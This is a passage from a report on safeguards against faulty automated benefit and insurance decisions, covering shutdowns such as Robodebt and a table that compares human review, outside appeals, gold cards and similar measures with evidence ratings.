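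Court orders and shutdowns have had the clearest results, because a method an agency no longer uses can't produce new errors. Court orders or shutdowns ended Robodebt's income averaging, Michigan's computer-only fraud findings and Arkansas's home-care formula.

What happens after a shutdown is less certain. Arkansas soon introduced a different assessment, and in 2021 Michigan was still collecting old alleged debts from people it had cleared of fraud. Shutdowns also tend to come late. Robodebt had reached about 433,000 people before the government stopped using income averaging, whereas Amsterdam stopped after 1,600 applications because it had checked for the problem.

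| Safeguard | Where tried | Result | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each denial | Michigan; most US health insurers | Fewer reversals where staff took part, but still 44%; experiments show that experts follow wrong advice | Mixed |
| Live trial before launch, with a readiness to stop | Amsterdam | City dropped a biased tool after about 1,600 applications | Good, from one trial |
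| Automatic outside review | Medicare Advantage | Reviewer reversed 3% of cases in 2022; insurers reverse most appealed denials before that | Mixed |
| Outside review on request | Four US states | Reviewers reversed 46% of denials | Good for the few who get there |
| Gold cards | Texas | 3% of providers qualified | Mixed; little reach |
| Public denial rates | US federal health programs | First figures in 2026, without counts or types of care | Absent so far |
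| Detailed data for a regulator | Massachusetts | State banned prior authorization for many services | Mixed; effect on denials not yet known |
| Voluntary pledge | US health insurers | Insurers report 11% fewer prior authorizations | Absent |
| Agency checks its own records first | UK Child Benefit | Cleared more than a fifth of suspended families | Good |
| Payment continues during the dispute | Idaho; UK Child Benefit since 2026 | Protected about 4,000 care budgets in Idaho | Mixed; low cost on the UK's 2025 figures |
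| Agency must prove its case | Michigan | About 44,000 fraud findings reversed | Good for correction; may clear some who cheated |
| Penalties and pay rules | Medicare star ratings; Medicare's AI pilot | Insurers concede more appeals; no clear drop in first denials | Mixed |
| Court order or shutdown | Australia, Michigan, Arkansas | Ended the faulty method | Good for stopping harm; replacements largely untested |
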